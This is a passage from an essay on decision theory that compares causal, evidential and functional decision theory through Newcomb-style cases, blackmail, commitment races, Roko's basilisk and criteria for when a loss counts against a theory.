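Other commenters proposed a version with higher stakes. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have explained how to build a safe superintelligence. It landed tails, so Omega asks you to murder 15 people. One participant replied that you are more likely to have gone insane than to have received such an offer. Others called this a dodge, because the problem stipulates that you are sane and that Omega is honest. But the reply is sound advice for an actual person, since she would have to be more confident that the offer is real than that she is thinking clearly.

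### Judging the act or the policy

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, which grew out of his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, Schwarz rejects the reasoning about policies even when every stipulation holds. In one of his cases, you have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if made public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. She is an extremely reliable but not infallible predictor, and you are certain that nothing like this will ever happen again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. She probably wouldn't have threatened you if you were the kind of person who refuses, but she has, and refusing now can't change that.

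FDT recommends refusing here only if the blackmailer is extraordinarily accurate. If ruin costs $1,000,000, payers lose about $1 on average and refusers lose $1,000,000 multiplied by her error rate, so refusing is better only if she errs less than about once in a million. Against any blackmailer who errs more often, FDT recommends paying, as Schwarz does. Few victims will ever meet a blackmailer this accurate, but his example is still a fair test of FDT because he stipulates that she is extremely reliable.

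The transparent version of Newcomb's problem leads to the same disagreement without a threat. The agent can see inside both boxes. The first holds $1,000, and the predictor put $1,000,000 in the second if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. CDT and EDT agents who see the million take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000, while an FDT agent takes only the second box and leaves with $1,000,000.

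Among people looking at a full box, those who take both boxes gain an extra $1,000. But few people disposed to take both ever see a full box, so on average they leave with far less than people who would take one box whatever they saw. Schwarz accepts comparing average winnings when deciding what kind of agent to build, but he denies that this comparison shows what a person standing in front of the money should do.

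MacAskill (2019) presses the point with a case called Bomb in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. You must take one of two boxes, Left or Right. Right is safe but costs $100. Left is free but contains a live bomb, and taking it will burn you to death. A predictor, long dead, put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right. Her predictions were wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. Her note says that she predicted Right, and you can see the bomb. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn what you did.

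FDT recommends taking Left. If your life is worth $10 million to you, a policy of taking Right costs $100, while a policy of taking Left costs

$10,000,000 × 10⁻²⁴ = $10⁻¹⁷

on average. Almost everyone with the second policy finds no bomb and keeps the $100. You are the one in a trillion trillion who finds a bomb and dies. MacAskill objects that the theory is telling you to choose an option that is certain to be worse for you than the alternative.

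*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compares Bomb to ransomware. A criminal can encrypt a company's files and charge $100 to restore them. If the company refuses, it takes a large loss and the criminal has wasted his effort, so he attacks only companies he expects to pay. He leaves a company that never pays alone, except on the rare occasion when he misjudges it and it takes the large loss. The post accepts this loss as a consequence of a good policy. It says that FDT's critics judge the branch the agent is in while its defenders judge her policy, and that the word "rational" doesn't settle who is right.

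The comparison makes it harder to refuse blackmail on FDT's grounds while rejecting FDT's verdict in Bomb. If the victim should refuse because refusers receive fewer threats, the same reasoning applies equally to the person looking at the bomb. Schwarz avoids this inconsistency by rejecting both verdicts. A defender of FDT can avoid it by accepting both, but must then say that a person should burn to death for a $100 saving she will never receive.

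However, a liar would find Bomb hard to exploit. Let u be the chance that the bomb would be in Left whatever you were disposed to do. A policy of taking Left then costs about u × $10,000,000, which is more than $100 if u is above 1 in 100,000. An FDT agent with more doubt than that about how the box was filled, such as one who found a bomb and a stranger's note on her doorstep, would take Right.

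Schwarz also describes a case without a predictor. In Procreation, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Because his father's decision was another run of the same procedure, the man might never have existed if FDT recommended against having children. He would rather exist and be miserable than not exist, so under FDT he should have children.

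Procreation has the same structure as the transparent boxes. The man already exists, just as the person in front of the boxes can already see the million, and in each case FDT recommends giving something up for the sake of what the agent already has. Someone who defends leaving the $1,000 behind can hardly object to that principle. But Procreation removes one common justification, that the agent's own disposition has benefited him over his lifetime. Nobody examined his disposition before he was born, and CDT agents in his position also exist and have better lives than he does.

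### Committing yourself instead

One can also defend these policies as commitments. Before the predictor examined him, even a CDT agent would bind himself to taking one box, and *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, an essay by Yudkowsky, points out that an AI that can rewrite its own code can do this easily. A person might also make one general commitment, to act in every situation as she would have wanted to bind herself to act. Refusing blackmail then follows from that commitment, so she doesn't have to claim that refusing is the best act when the threat arrives.

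Soldiers and people who keep deathbed promises sometimes accept a terrible result because they had committed themselves, and we don't usually think they misunderstood their options. Someone can therefore agree with Schwarz that taking Left in Bomb is a bad act and still think the agent's commitment to taking it was a good one when she made it.

But a CDT agent's commitment doesn't cover everything that FDT does, because it has causal benefits only if it comes before the prediction. Suppose a predictor examines you on Monday and you commit yourself on Tuesday. CDT gives you no reason on Tuesday to include Monday's predictor in the commitment, whereas FDT treats that predictor like any other. The commitment also has to hold, because a person who would give in when she saw the bomb never had the policy, and an accurate predictor would have known that.

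*Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a LessWrong post, objects that decision theories say which decisions are sensible, not which dispositions are useful or how to program an AI. A commenter replied that this wins the argument only by definition. The distinction does identify a point of disagreement between the two sides. Someone deciding whether to pay a blackmailer today needs advice about an act, whereas a programmer writing code that criminals will read needs advice about a policy.

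Even the programmer doesn't have to choose FDT. Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares about others and has a vengeful streak. In the blackmail example, a victim who values defying the blackmailer at more than $9,000 will prefer to refuse, even though paying $1,000 would avoid $10,000 of harm. A blackmailer who knows this will leave him alone. Similarly, a prisoner who cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own will stay silent without reasoning about copies of herself.

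Such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks this hardly matters because the situation almost never arises. He also notes that the best design depends on the environment. If someone rewarded CDT agents and punished FDT agents, an engineer should not build an FDT agent. But pride doesn't protect anyone from a person who threatens everybody. A proud victim suffers the $10,000 of harm too, so the 4.8% limit matters to whoever decides how much pride to build in.

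Defenders of FDT often say that critics have misunderstood the problems, as in the August 2025 LessWrong post *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*. This is true of some objections. Critics who say that FDT agents will pay any stranger with a story about a coin ignore the stipulation that Omega is honest, and those who say that FDT agents keep getting blackmailed overlook how the blackmailer picks her victims. But the charge doesn't fit Schwarz's example of the $1 demand. He specifies a blackmailer who can err, so that an FDT agent could receive a threat. He grants that refusers are less likely to receive threats, but disputes whether the agent should care about that.

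### Whether FDT's calculation has an answer

All of these verdicts assume that an FDT agent can work out what would happen if her decision procedure gave a different output. But a procedure that outputs "refuse" for a given letter cannot also output "pay". Philosophers call a statement about what would follow from an impossibility a counterpossible. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, treats the lack of a satisfactory theory of counterpossibles and FDT's counterintuitive verdicts as separate challenges to FDT.

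Schwarz explains the danger by comparing it to proof by contradiction. To prove that there is no largest prime, a mathematician supposes that there is one and derives a contradiction. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction. If supposing that the procedure outputs "pay" works the same way, it follows that the blackmailer takes $1,000, that she gives the agent $1 million, and that she turns into a round square. The agent then cannot use the supposition to compare paying with refusing.

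Another question is what else the agent should hold fixed when she imagines FDT giving different advice. Suppose FDT recommends refusing one blackmailer and paying another, and she imagines that it recommended paying the first. If she cannot assume that its advice about the second stays the same, then, as Schwarz points out, FDT could recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

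Jessica Taylor (jessicata on LessWrong) goes further in *A cat-belling problem for FDT* (October 2026). She considers statements about what would follow if a particular program halted when it doesn't, or returned an answer that it doesn't return. A mathematical theory strong enough to reason about programs can prove what a halting program returns, so adding a false answer makes the theory inconsistent. Taylor believes there are no well-defined facts about what would be true in such a case. Since FDT needs those facts, she concludes that it is ill-defined and that nobody can adequately formalise it. Her title alludes to the fable in which the mice agree that the cat should wear a bell but have no way to attach it.

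Yudkowsky and Soares had already said that constructing such dependencies is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Taylor quotes this, but disputes their claim elsewhere in the paper that the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical. She argues against their specific formula, not against updateless decision theory or versions of EDT that reason about logical facts.

Schwarz himself suggests a possible repair. He asks why an agent shouldn't simply suppose that she is the kind of agent who pays, which is possible because some agents do. The illustration with blackmailers worked this way. It compared the average losses of people who pay with those of people who refuse, and didn't involve working out what would happen if a refuser's procedure were a different mathematical function. This approach is enough for a programmer choosing between two designs, but it doesn't tell an agent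 who already knows her own code which other people and machines she should count as running the same procedure.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* proposes a working substitute. The agent first calculates the best act under CDT and its expected value. She then looks for processes elsewhere that probably compute the same function as her own decision process, at least for this choice. For each one, she finds the policy with the highest expected value if that process responds as she does, allowing for the chance that the link doesn't exist. If the policy has a higher expected value than the CDT act, she adopts it. Otherwise she follows CDT.

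The post uses this procedure to answer two of MacAskill's other objections. He imagined two calculators that are identical except that one prints a minus sign exactly where the other doesn't, and argued that no fact determines whether they run the same algorithm. The post replies that an agent only needs to be able to use either machine to predict the other, and she can do that if she knows how to translate one display into the other.

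MacAskill's other worry was that FDT must switch suddenly from two boxes to one at some point as a crude predictor becomes more sophisticated. According to the post, this is what one should expect:

- A predictor who judges people only by nationality doesn't respond to how they decide, so the agent takes both boxes.
- A perceptive human has some insight into how the agent thinks, but usually too little to make one-boxing worthwhile.
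- A predictor who runs a faithful simulation does respond to her decision, so she takes one box.
- If the agent can tell whether she is in the simulation, she takes one box there and both in reality.

This narrows the class of Newcomb problems in which the agent takes one box, which was another of MacAskill's complaints. The agent would take both boxes when facing Neal's statistical predictor, who sorts people by facts such as height and education.

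The substitute also gives no special authority to someone who claims to be a predictor. The agent examines his record, preferably with randomised trials, and is more sceptical of a claim to see the future than of a claim to read intentions. If he can't show any link between her decision and his prediction, she acts as a CDT agent would. But the proposal doesn't refute Taylor. The post accepts that every supposition about an act the agent won't perform is false and will lead to a contradiction if she pushes it far enough, and it relies on her stopping before that point.

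### When both sides commit first

So far, only the victim has chosen a policy, but blackmailers can choose one too. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* argues that a predictor who acts on what you would have done is in effect another player in a game. Its example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum, and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. Responders who reject low offers teach proposers to make fairer ones.

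Now suppose they are dividing $100 and both can bind themselves in advance. If the proposer knows that the responder will reject anything below $40, her best offer is $40. If the proposer has already bound herself to offer $10 and nothing more, the responder's best course is to accept it. Each therefore wants to be bound first. If both bind themselves before learning what the other has done, the proposer offers $10, the responder rejects it, and both get nothing.

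The same can happen with blackmail. In a version of the earlier example, the blackmailer demands $1,000, threatens $10,000 of harm, and would lose $10,000 herself by carrying out the threat. She could build a machine that threatens her victim whatever he is disposed to do and automatically does the harm if he refuses.

| | Victim can still choose | Victim has bound himself to refuse |
|---|---|---|
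| **Blackmailer can still choose** | Whoever binds themselves first gets their way | She leaves him alone and nobody loses anything |
| **Blackmailer has built the machine** | He pays her $1,000 | Each of them loses $10,000 |

Threatening everyone looks like a poor strategy if the blackmailer takes people's policies as given. If a share x of her victims refuse, she earns $1,000 × (1 − x) − $10,000x per victim, so she loses money once x exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. If her predictions are 95% accurate, she does better by threatening only expected payers once more than about 0.5% of people refuse. The machine might help her by changing people's policies. Victims who know that refusing doesn't deter her have a reason to pay, just as paying was the better policy in the illustration when more than 4.8% of blackmailers threatened everyone.

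Good predictors can make this race worse, because neither party has to wait for the other to act visibly. A victim who studies the blackmailer carefully may discover that she has already built the machine, which gives him a reason to pay. He therefore has a motive to commit to refusing before he looks. The blackmailer likewise has a motive not to find out whether he is a refuser. Two agents who can both foresee the result can still end up in the bottom right-hand corner of the table, because each committed without looking and hoped the other would predict this and give in.

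FDT doesn't determine whether the blackmailer or the victim should give way. If the victim is sure to pay, the blackmailer's best policy is to threaten, and if the blackmailer is sure to be deterred, the victim's best policy is to refuse. The victim could follow a subtler rule of refusing people who threaten only expected payers and paying people who would have threatened anyone. This saves him $9,000 in a single encounter with the machine, but it also rewards blackmailers for building machines, and more of them will build one once they know about the rule.

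Conditional commitments work better when the parties can inspect each other. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* cites research on program equilibrium, in which players submit computer programs that can read each other's source code before they act. In Tennenholtz's 2004 version, a program cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own. Barasz and colleagues (2014) later achieved cooperation between programs with different code. Each program's commitment depends on the other's, so neither player has to rush to commit first. A person who receives an anonymous blackmail letter can't inspect the sender this way, so he has to rely on his estimate of how many blackmailers would have written to him whatever he was like.

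### Roko's basilisk

Roko's basilisk, named after the LessWrong user who proposed it, is a threat that people attribute to a predictor that doesn't exist. *What If We Could Have A Future?*, a hostile opinion piece in Defector, describes it as the idea that an all-powerful artificial intelligence might one day punish everyone who foresaw its arrival and didn't help to build it. People who have thought of this possibility would then supposedly be wise to start helping now.

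The first reason to ignore the imagined AI's threat is that nobody has made it. A blackmailer who sends a letter exists, knows whom she is writing to and can do some harm. Here, people have imagined both the agent and its policy, and the result has frightened them. Anyone who repeats the story has no more evidence of what such an AI would do than the person he tells, so he deserves even less belief than an impostor who claims to have made a prediction himself.

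The AI would also gain nothing by punishing people once it existed. They would already have helped or not, and punishing them would use up resources without making its creation any earlier. An AI that followed CDT would therefore not punish anyone. An AI that chose its policy as FDT does might punish people if the expectation of punishment had made them help. But that gives it a reason to target only people who would give in, not those who would ignore the threat, just as a selective blackmailer leaves a known refuser alone.

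That leaves an AI that would punish everyone who failed to help, whatever they were disposed to do. Refusing wouldn't deter this AI, just as refusing doesn't deter a blackmailer who threatens everyone. But before helping, a person would need a reason to think this AI more likely than one that punished people for helping, or one that punished nobody. The basilisk story contains no such reason.

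## Judging when a loss counts against a decision theory

CDT agents pay the seller of the two boxes, EDT agents pay the writer of the termite letter, and an FDT agent burns to death to save $100. If losing in some possible situation were enough to refute a theory, no theory would survive, because anyone can invent a situation in which a theory's followers lose. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a mind reader who gives people $1,000,000 only if she predicts that they follow EDT. FDT agents get nothing from her, but that is no reason to think they choose badly.

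### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares propose to count a loss against a decision theory only if the problem is fair. Informally, a problem is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in that problem. Her behaviour has to include what she would do in situations that may not arise, since the reward in counterfactual mugging depends on what she would have done had the coin landed the other way.

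Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard. The predictor leaves the opaque box empty for everyone she expects to take both boxes, whatever their reasons. *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* contrasts her with a being who rewards people for listing their options in English and choosing the last in alphabetical order. Someone who reaches the same choice by another method gets nothing.

It can be hard to tell whether a loss counts against a decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a game in which someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The payoff depends only on the act, but the FDT agent always loses because she acts as her copy does, while other agents may win. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing her score with a CDT agent's score in the matching game, where the copy is of the CDT agent, but they don't know how to find the matching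 game in general.

*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) constructs a case that raises this difficulty for any decision theory X. You may take a transparent box holding $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. You know that the opaque box is empty if X permits taking it and holds $2,000 otherwise.

- If X recommends the transparent box, its followers get $1,000 and anyone who takes the opaque box gets $2,000.
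- If X recommends the opaque box, its followers get nothing and anyone who takes the transparent box gets $1,000.
- If X permits either, the opaque box is empty, so a theory that always takes the transparent box never does worse than X and may do better.

Whoever fills the boxes only needs to work out what decision theory X recommends, without predicting or examining the person choosing, and the boxes are the same for everyone. The problem therefore seems fair, but some rival theory does better than X in it.

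One reply is that followers of X face a different problem because they have different beliefs. If they know which theory they follow, they take their own choice as evidence about what X permits, and so about what is in the opaque box. Other people's choices don't provide this evidence. Skalse thinks this reply might work, but it would also stop us from comparing the winnings of CDT and EDT agents in Newcomb's problem, since agents who know their own theories have different beliefs about the opaque box there too.

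The fairness requirement is still useful without an exact definition. It excludes both losses caused by false beliefs and the mind reader who rewards followers of EDT. But Skalse's recipe shows that followers of one theory can earn less than followers of a rival in an apparently fair problem without having made a mistake.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The best-known argument that judges rationality by winnings concerns Newcomb's problem. Everyone can foresee that one-boxers will win far more on average than two-boxers, so one-boxers ask them, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

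David Lewis (1981) replied for the two-boxers in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that they never had a choice about whether to have a million. There was no million to take when they chose, because the predictor had reserved it for people she expected to choose irrationally. The philosopher James Joyce defended the same view in a 1999 book, in a passage that *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* quotes. In it, Rachel takes the $1,000 and Irene refuses it. Rachel admits that she would be better off as the refusing type, but says she is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice".

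Yudkowsky answers in his essay that Irene had better options only because the predictor foresaw her choice, which Rachel could have made too. Envying someone's genes is reasonable if a predictor rewards genes, but if you envy only a person's choice, you should make the same choice.

*Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (Wells 2019) defends Rachel with a variant called Bluecomb. An observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box for people with blue eyes and nothing for anyone else. Suppose blue-eyed people tend to take one box and others tend to take both. The one-boxers end up far richer, but each of them wasted $1,000. Wells says the same of Newcomb's problem, with a feature of the brain in place of eye colour.

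The comparison doesn't settle the matter, because an EDT agent who knows her own eye colour also takes both boxes in Bluecomb. Her choice there is no evidence about the observer's judgement, but in Newcomb's problem it is strong evidence about the prediction. She can therefore agree that winnings prove nothing in Bluecomb and still think they matter in Newcomb's problem.

Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, calls Rachel's reply the "opportunity defence". In a Frankfurt case, a hidden controller would force a man to act in a certain way if he were about to do anything else, but the man acts that way on his own and the controller never intervenes. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts the usual claim that this man has no opportunity to do otherwise can't use the opportunity defence. A two-boxer who rejects that claim still can.

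Lewis concluded that the dispute was a standoff. Both sides can agree that a fair comparison should hold fixed anything the choice makes no difference to, but they disagree about what counts as making a difference. If only causes count, the contents of the box should stay fixed and two-boxing wins, but if evidence counts too, the contents should vary with the choice and one-boxing wins. *Why one-box?*, a dialogue on LessWrong, similarly argues that two-boxers who call Newcomb's problem "unfair" mean only that the agent who wins most isn't the one who makes the winning decision.

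Lewis also tried to turn the taunt against one-boxers, by imagining a predictor who leaves a million for people she expects to make whichever choice is irrational according to EDT. Suppose that choice is taking one box. Once the agent knows the predictor's rule, taking one box is strong evidence of a million, so EDT recommends it. The same reasoning applies if the choice is taking both. No such predictor is possible, so an EDT agent can't knowingly make the choice that the predictor doesn't reward, as a two-boxer does.

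### Newcomb University

Intuition is no better at breaking the standoff. Elga (2020), in *Newcomb University*, tells the story of a visitor, Ms Neutra, who meets a professor from each side. Professor Causey follows CDT and keeps putting his finger in what look like electrical outlets. Each outlet scans the brain of anyone who approaches and predicts whether that person will touch it:

| | The outlet predicted a touch | The outlet predicted no touch |
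|---|---|---|
| Touch it | A shock | A pleasant melody |
| Don't touch it | A slightly worse shock | Nothing |

Touching is better whichever prediction was made, so Causey touches every outlet he passes. The predictions are so accurate that he always gets a shock and has never heard the melody. Those who walk past without touching the outlets are unharmed.

Professor Evidentia follows EDT and wants to spare Neutra pain, so she prepares to shock Neutra with a stun gun. Last week a device predicted whether she would do this, and if it predicted that she wouldn't, it gave Neutra 20 equally painful shocks. Evidentia reasons that Neutra will almost certainly have suffered only one shock in total if she fires, and 20 if she doesn't. Neutra remembers what happened and tries to tell her, but Evidentia puts her fingers in her ears, because if she knew, she would no longer want to fire, and the device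 would have predicted that and given Neutra the 20 shocks.

Neutra thinks both professors are mad. But both of their situations have the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Touching the outlet corresponds to taking both boxes, and firing the stun gun corresponds to taking one. Anyone who thinks Causey should keep his hands in his pockets should also think that Evidentia should fire.

Elga suspects that at least one of our reactions is wrong, but he doesn't conclude that both theories are. He also suspects that a defender of either theory must explain why the wrong answer is so tempting. It may be tempting partly because readers don't fully accept the stipulations. If Causey seriously suspected that the outlets were ordinary, and Evidentia seriously suspected that her device was a smoke detector, each should stop under either theory.

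### Three kinds of loss

The losses in these disputes differ in kind. A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem gets a smaller prize. A man whom Death finds wherever he goes suffers a penalty he couldn't avoid. The buyer in the Adversarial Offer pays $1 for a box that the seller has probably left empty, when he could have walked away for free.

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider it much worse for a theory if its followers pay money they could have kept than if they win a smaller prize than a rival's followers. No theory can realistically be expected to earn the most every time, since for any theory there is a problem that rewards a rival more. But a problem can reward the rival without making anyone pay money she could have kept. In Skalse's problem, for example, nobody leaves with less than she brought.

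"Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists" also gives a practical reason to take the Adversarial Offer seriously. Someone who thinks one-boxing is right might still follow CDT, because nobody is likely to offer her Newcomb's problem and her expected loss from getting it wrong is negligible. She can't dismiss the Adversarial Offer this way, because a seller who profits from CDT agents has a reason to look for them.

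Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* (2019) is a dialogue between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. They play for $10,000 and $1,000,000 against a predictor who is 90% accurate, and they propose different ways to compare winnings.

Erica compares the average winnings of people who choose one way with those of people who choose the other. One-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $110,000, so she concludes that Chloe, who took both boxes, chose badly. Chloe holds a person's circumstances fixed and asks what that person would have won by choosing differently. Two-boxers find the million only 10% of the time, so one-boxing in their circumstances would have averaged $100,000, which is $10,000 less than taking both boxes. By the same method, Erica would have gained $10,000 by taking both.

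Each comparison favours the person who proposed it, so neither can settle Newcomb's problem. A loss on both comparisons is different, because neither side can say the comparison was rigged. The Adversarial Offer causes such a loss. Buyers lose 25 cents on average and people who decline lose nothing, so buyers do worse on Erica's comparison. They also do worse on Chloe's, because declining would have brought them $0 whatever the seller had put in the boxes.

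A causalist can object that people who decline also miss an opportunity, since both boxes are probably full for them and buying one would have earned them at least $1.25 on average. But this objection relies on Chloe's comparison, and on Erica's, people who decline do better than buyers.

A smaller prize can fail both comparisons too. In another of Gallow's games, envelope Y always holds $20. Envelope X holds $100 if the predictor, who is again 90% accurate, foresaw that the player would take Y, and otherwise nothing. If Chloe deliberates until neither envelope looks better, she ends up taking X with probability 7/8. Her average is:

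7/8 × (0.1 × $100) + 1/8 × $20 = $11.25

She could have had $20 every time, whatever the predictor foresaw, so she can't blame her circumstances. In the version Gallow published in 2021, Chloe concludes that the sign of rationality is long-run wealth creation rather than long-run wealth.

The decisive feature of the Adversarial Offer is therefore that the better option pays the same whatever the forecast. The buyer also loses his own money, which matters for a different reason. It gives someone a motive to make the offer, whereas nobody makes money by handing out Gallow's envelopes.

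### Losses spread over time

The Monday offer, in which the buyer pays 20 cents to avoid seeing the boxes on Tuesday, turns an average loss into a certain one. But it involves two decisions on different days, and philosophers disagree about whether a Dutch book of this kind shows that an agent is irrational.

The argument for counting the loss against the decision theory is that the buyer's change of mind between Monday and Tuesday is unexplained. But each decision may be the best one open to him at the time. On Monday he can't control what he will do on Tuesday, so he plans around it as he would around a business partner's expensive habit.

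Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that some of the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility, which CDT and EDT both do, are Dutch books. It would be odd to accept Dutch books as a reason to maximise expected utility and then ignore them when judging CDT or EDT, though someone might have other reasons for maximising expected utility. Oesterheld and Conitzer also urge caution about judging theories by sequences of choices, and say that the subject needs more research. Conitzer had already published a Dutch book against some EDT agents in 2015, based on Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about memory loss.

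Wells presents another sequence in which EDT agents do worse. A fair coin determines whether a box holds a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. You must either take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, and paying has no advantage. A predictor has foreseen which you will do and set a light. The light is on if the box holds the cheque and she foresaw that you would take it for free, and off if the box holds the bill and she foresaw that you would pay. In the other two cases, she tossed a coin to set it. Before choosing, you may either look at the light or pay $2,000 not to look.

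If the predictor never errs, an EDT agent who has looked assigns these values:

| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $3,000 for the box | $3,000 | −$3,667 |
| Take it for free | $2,667 | −$4,000 |

For example, if the light is on and she pays, the predictor must have foreseen this, so the box can't hold the bill. She therefore pays whether the light is on or off, and loses $2,000 on average. She foresees this before looking, so she prefers to pay the $2,000 fee and then take the box for free. The box is worth $1,000 on average, so she loses $1,000 overall. A CDT agent looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average.

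A coin toss determines whether the box contains the cheque, so followers of both theories find it equally often, and an EDT agent can't say that CDT agents had better opportunities. *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* rejects Wells's argument. It identifies four decision problems that his description might mean and argues that EDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents in all of them. A baseball example by Frank Arntzenius led to a similar dispute. Schwarz says that CDT agents consistently do better if the example is repeated, while *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'* (2012) calls the example subtly incoherent.

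EDT agents would avoid the loss in Wells's case if they could bind themselves in advance to look and then take the box for free. Some philosophers hold that a loss doesn't count against a theory if only agents who can't bind themselves suffer it. Wells answers that CDT agents can't bind themselves either, yet they do better, so the inability can't explain the difference. He excuses a loss only when no theory would let agents avoid it without binding themselves.

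This weaker excuse doesn't help CDT with the Monday offer, since an EDT agent refuses the fee on Monday and the boxes on Tuesday without binding herself to anything. However, CDT's mistake is Tuesday's purchase, not Monday's fee, and that purchase fails both comparisons even without the Monday offer. The Dutch book makes the loss certain but doesn't show a second mistake.

### The test applied to each case

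A loss in a fair problem counts against a decision theory if people who choose differently do better, which is Erica's comparison, and a different choice would also have been better in the loser's own circumstances, which is Chloe's. If only one of these is true, the loss just reflects the disagreement between the theories.

Erica's comparison also depends on whom we count. Among owners who receive the termite letter, payers do better than refusers, but among all owners they do worse. Counting all owners is fairer because the letter's writer selects who receives it. Similarly, in Torture, where a prisoner pays to make a red warning light less informative, we should count prisoners rather than red lights.

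| Case | Who loses, and what kind of loss | Do people who choose differently do better? | Would a different choice have been better in the same circumstances? | Does the loss count against the theory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | CDT: smaller prize | Yes | No | Standoff |
| Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes | CDT and EDT: smaller prize | Yes | No | Standoff |
| The man who asks for $100 | Anyone who believes him: avoidable payment | Yes | Yes | No, the belief is false |
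| Pascal's mugging | All three theories, if value has no limit: avoidable payment | Nearly always | Nearly always | Only against unlimited value |
| Matching pennies, when free to leave | CDT: avoidable payment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adversarial Offer | CDT: avoidable payment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Monday offer | CDT: avoidable payment | Yes | Yes, by refusing both offers | Yes, but the mistake is Tuesday's |
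| Paying $60 to swap boxes | CDT: penalty, since keeping the box costs $100 | Yes | No | Standoff |
| Death in Damascus | Everyone: unavoidable penalty | No | Yes | No |
| Refusing to pay for Death's coin toss | CDT: smaller chance of survival | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the story is complete |
| "You will give me $5" | A literal-minded EDT agent: avoidable payment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Termite letter (XOR Blackmail) | EDT: avoidable payment | Yes, among all owners | Yes | Yes, on the wider count |
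| Paying $1 not to see into the box | EDT: avoidable payment | Not if they then take both boxes | Yes | Standoff with CDT |
| Torture | EDT: avoidable payment | Yes, among all prisoners | Yes | Yes, on the wider count |
| Blackmail by a perfect predictor | CDT and EDT: unavoidable once the threat arrives | Yes | No | Standoff |
| Counterfactual mugging | FDT: avoidable payment after the toss | No | Yes | Standoff |
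| Bomb | FDT: death, avoidable for $100 | No | Yes | Standoff |

Pascal's mugging needs separate treatment because comparing agents' winnings can't settle whether paying the mugger is a mistake. Almost everyone who pays him loses money, but an agent who places no limit on how valuable an outcome can be already expects to lose. She pays because there is a tiny chance that he is telling the truth, and past victims' losses can't prove that this chance is zero.
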